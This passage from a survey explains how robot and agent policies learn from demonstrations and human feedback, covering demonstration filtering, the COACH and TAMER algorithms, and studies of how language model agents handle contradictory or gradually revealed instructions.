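Later methods try to identify harmful demonstrations. In *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025), Annie Chen, Alec Lessing and colleagues train a policy on all the demonstrations and run it. They train a classifier to tell its successes from its failures, then drop the demonstrations that look more like the failures. Policies trained on the remaining demonstrations succeeded 15 to 35 percentage points more often than policies trained on the full set. *CUPID* (2025), by Christopher Agia, Rohan Sinha and colleagues, estimates how much each demonstration raises or lowers the policy's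 success rate in test runs. On robomimic tasks, policies trained on less than a third of the data sometimes matched the best earlier results.

This kind of selection keeps what works in the test runs, so the choice of runs affects transfer. If the robot is better at passing on the left, a filter may discard every demonstration of passing on the right. Success on the usual table would rise, but the robot would get stuck if someone pushed the table against the left-hand wall. Agia and colleagues report that their method could also pick out strategies that kept working under changed conditions. Someone has to include such conditions in the test runs, or label the two routes and keep both.

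### Feedback that changes as the agent improves

A careful teacher can sincerely give opposite judgements of the same action. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) showed this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* with an online experiment in which people trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing a forbidden area. After each step, they rated the dog on a scale from −50 (a mild shock) to 50 (praise and treats).

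The researchers had scripted the dog's behaviour. In the first two rounds, some people saw a bad dog that crossed the forbidden area, some saw an alright dog that took a detour, and some saw a good dog that took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. People who had seen the bad dog gave the first step of that round an average rating of 9.8, compared with −18.3 from those who had seen the alright dog and −10.8 from those who had seen the good one.

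An agent that counts judgements cannot easily distinguish such a teacher from a random one. If the teacher approves of the detour twice while the dog performs badly and criticises it twice after the dog improves, *d* returns to 0 and policy shaping gives the detour a probability of 0.50.

MacGlashan and colleagues instead interpret feedback as an estimate of the action's advantage, which is

*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)

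where *Q* is the reward the agent can expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*, and *V* is what it can expect from its usual behaviour there. Say the forbidden route is worth 1, the detour 2 and the shortest permitted route 3. The detour's advantage is 1 for a dog that usually takes the forbidden route, 0 for one that already takes the detour, and −1 for one that takes the shortest route. So praise should fade as a habit forms, and an action that once earned praise can later earn criticism.

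The theory fits the change of sign better than the exact ratings. It predicts a rating of about 0 for the dog that had always taken the detour, but that dog got the lowest average rating. People may have been punishing it for not improving.

Their algorithm, COACH, adjusts the weights θ of the agent's policy π after feedback *f*:

Δθ = α × *f* × ∇π(*a*|*s*) / π(*a*|*s*)

Here ∇π is the direction of weight change that makes the action more likely, and α sets the size of the change. Praise makes the recent action more likely, criticism makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. The agent doesn't store a value for the action, so later criticism doesn't contradict anything in its memory.

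TAMER, an earlier method, learns to predict the teacher's rating of each action and chooses the action with the highest prediction. This can fail when the teacher gives less praise over time. MacGlashan and colleagues trained a robot to stay still when it saw a ball, using many rapid rewards, and to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When both were present, it correctly stayed still, but after they gave it one reward for this, it began to move. If the rapid rewards had raised the predicted rating for staying to 10 and the prediction for moving was 5, a single reward of 1 would pull the prediction for staying down towards 1, eventually below 5. With COACH, any praise for staying makes staying more likely.

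The researchers also trained a wheeled robot to perform five behaviours with COACH and with TAMER. COACH learned all five, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simple ones but failed on the two that the trainer built up from earlier lessons. For one of these two, the trainer taught the robot to approach a ball and then turn away from it, and separately to do the same with a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot trained with COACH went back and forth between them. This is a small test of transfer, since the robot had practised with only one object at a time. But the trainer was one of the researchers, and the results are qualitative, so they don't show how well an ordinary owner would do.

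COACH does not estimate the teacher's reliability, so a mistaken judgement changes the policy as much as a correct one of the same size. Teachers also judge the agent by what they have seen it do, which may differ from what it has learned. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can settle on worse behaviour than necessary under three kinds of feedback, including feedback that follows the advantage. They proposed a version that updates in episodes and proved that it converges for all three.

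### Contradictory instructions to language model agents

A user may ask an agent for shorter reports and later complain that a report left out the figures. The agent could follow the latest instruction, try to satisfy both, or ask. The best choice depends on why the instructions differ. The agent should follow the latest one if the user has changed their mind, but not if it was a slip or applies only to one report.

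Ramaraj, Ortiz and Mohan (2021), in *Unpacking Human Teachers' Intentions for Natural Interactive Task Learning*, watched ten people teach a simulated robot, played by a researcher, to build walls. The teachers sometimes corrected or revised what they had taught, and sometimes only added to it. One teacher had used only cubes as "blocks", then introduced a cylinder and explained that some blocks are not shaped like cubes. An agent that always replaced the old lesson with the new one might stop calling cubes blocks.

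Rosie asks the teacher when two stored meanings of a word both fit. Language models seem to ask less often. In *Control Illusion* (2025), Yilin Geng, Haonan Li and colleagues gave six models pairs of incompatible formatting instructions, one from the developer and one from the user. The developer's instruction was supposed to take priority, but the models didn't follow it reliably. They tended to follow certain kinds of instruction regardless of who gave them, and seldom pointed out the conflict.

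*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), by Philippe Laban, Hiroaki Hayashi and colleagues, tested a milder problem, in which the user reveals a task's requirements gradually. Scores were 39% lower on average than when the models received everything at once. The models often guessed at missing details, attempted a full answer too early and kept relying on it after new information arrived. Corrections may cause similar trouble, since they also arrive after the agent has committed to an answer.

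An agent that can take actions can also test the teacher's advice. In Zhu and colleagues' financial-report task, the learner ran the teacher's suggested check and found that the check flagged the wrong line. Testing works for claims about the world, but the agent can't use it to find out how long the user wants a report to be.

In *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (2025), Yuanzhe Hu, Yu Wang and Julian McAuley gave agents long lists of facts in which later entries contradicted earlier ones, and told them to trust the later entries. Some agents answered about half of the direct questions correctly, but none reached 10% on questions that required combining several updated facts. Such questions are hard even without contradictions, and newer models may do better on these tests. Still, an agent that can repeat a correction when asked directly may fail to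 use it in working out something else, and a test with only direct questions would not reveal this.
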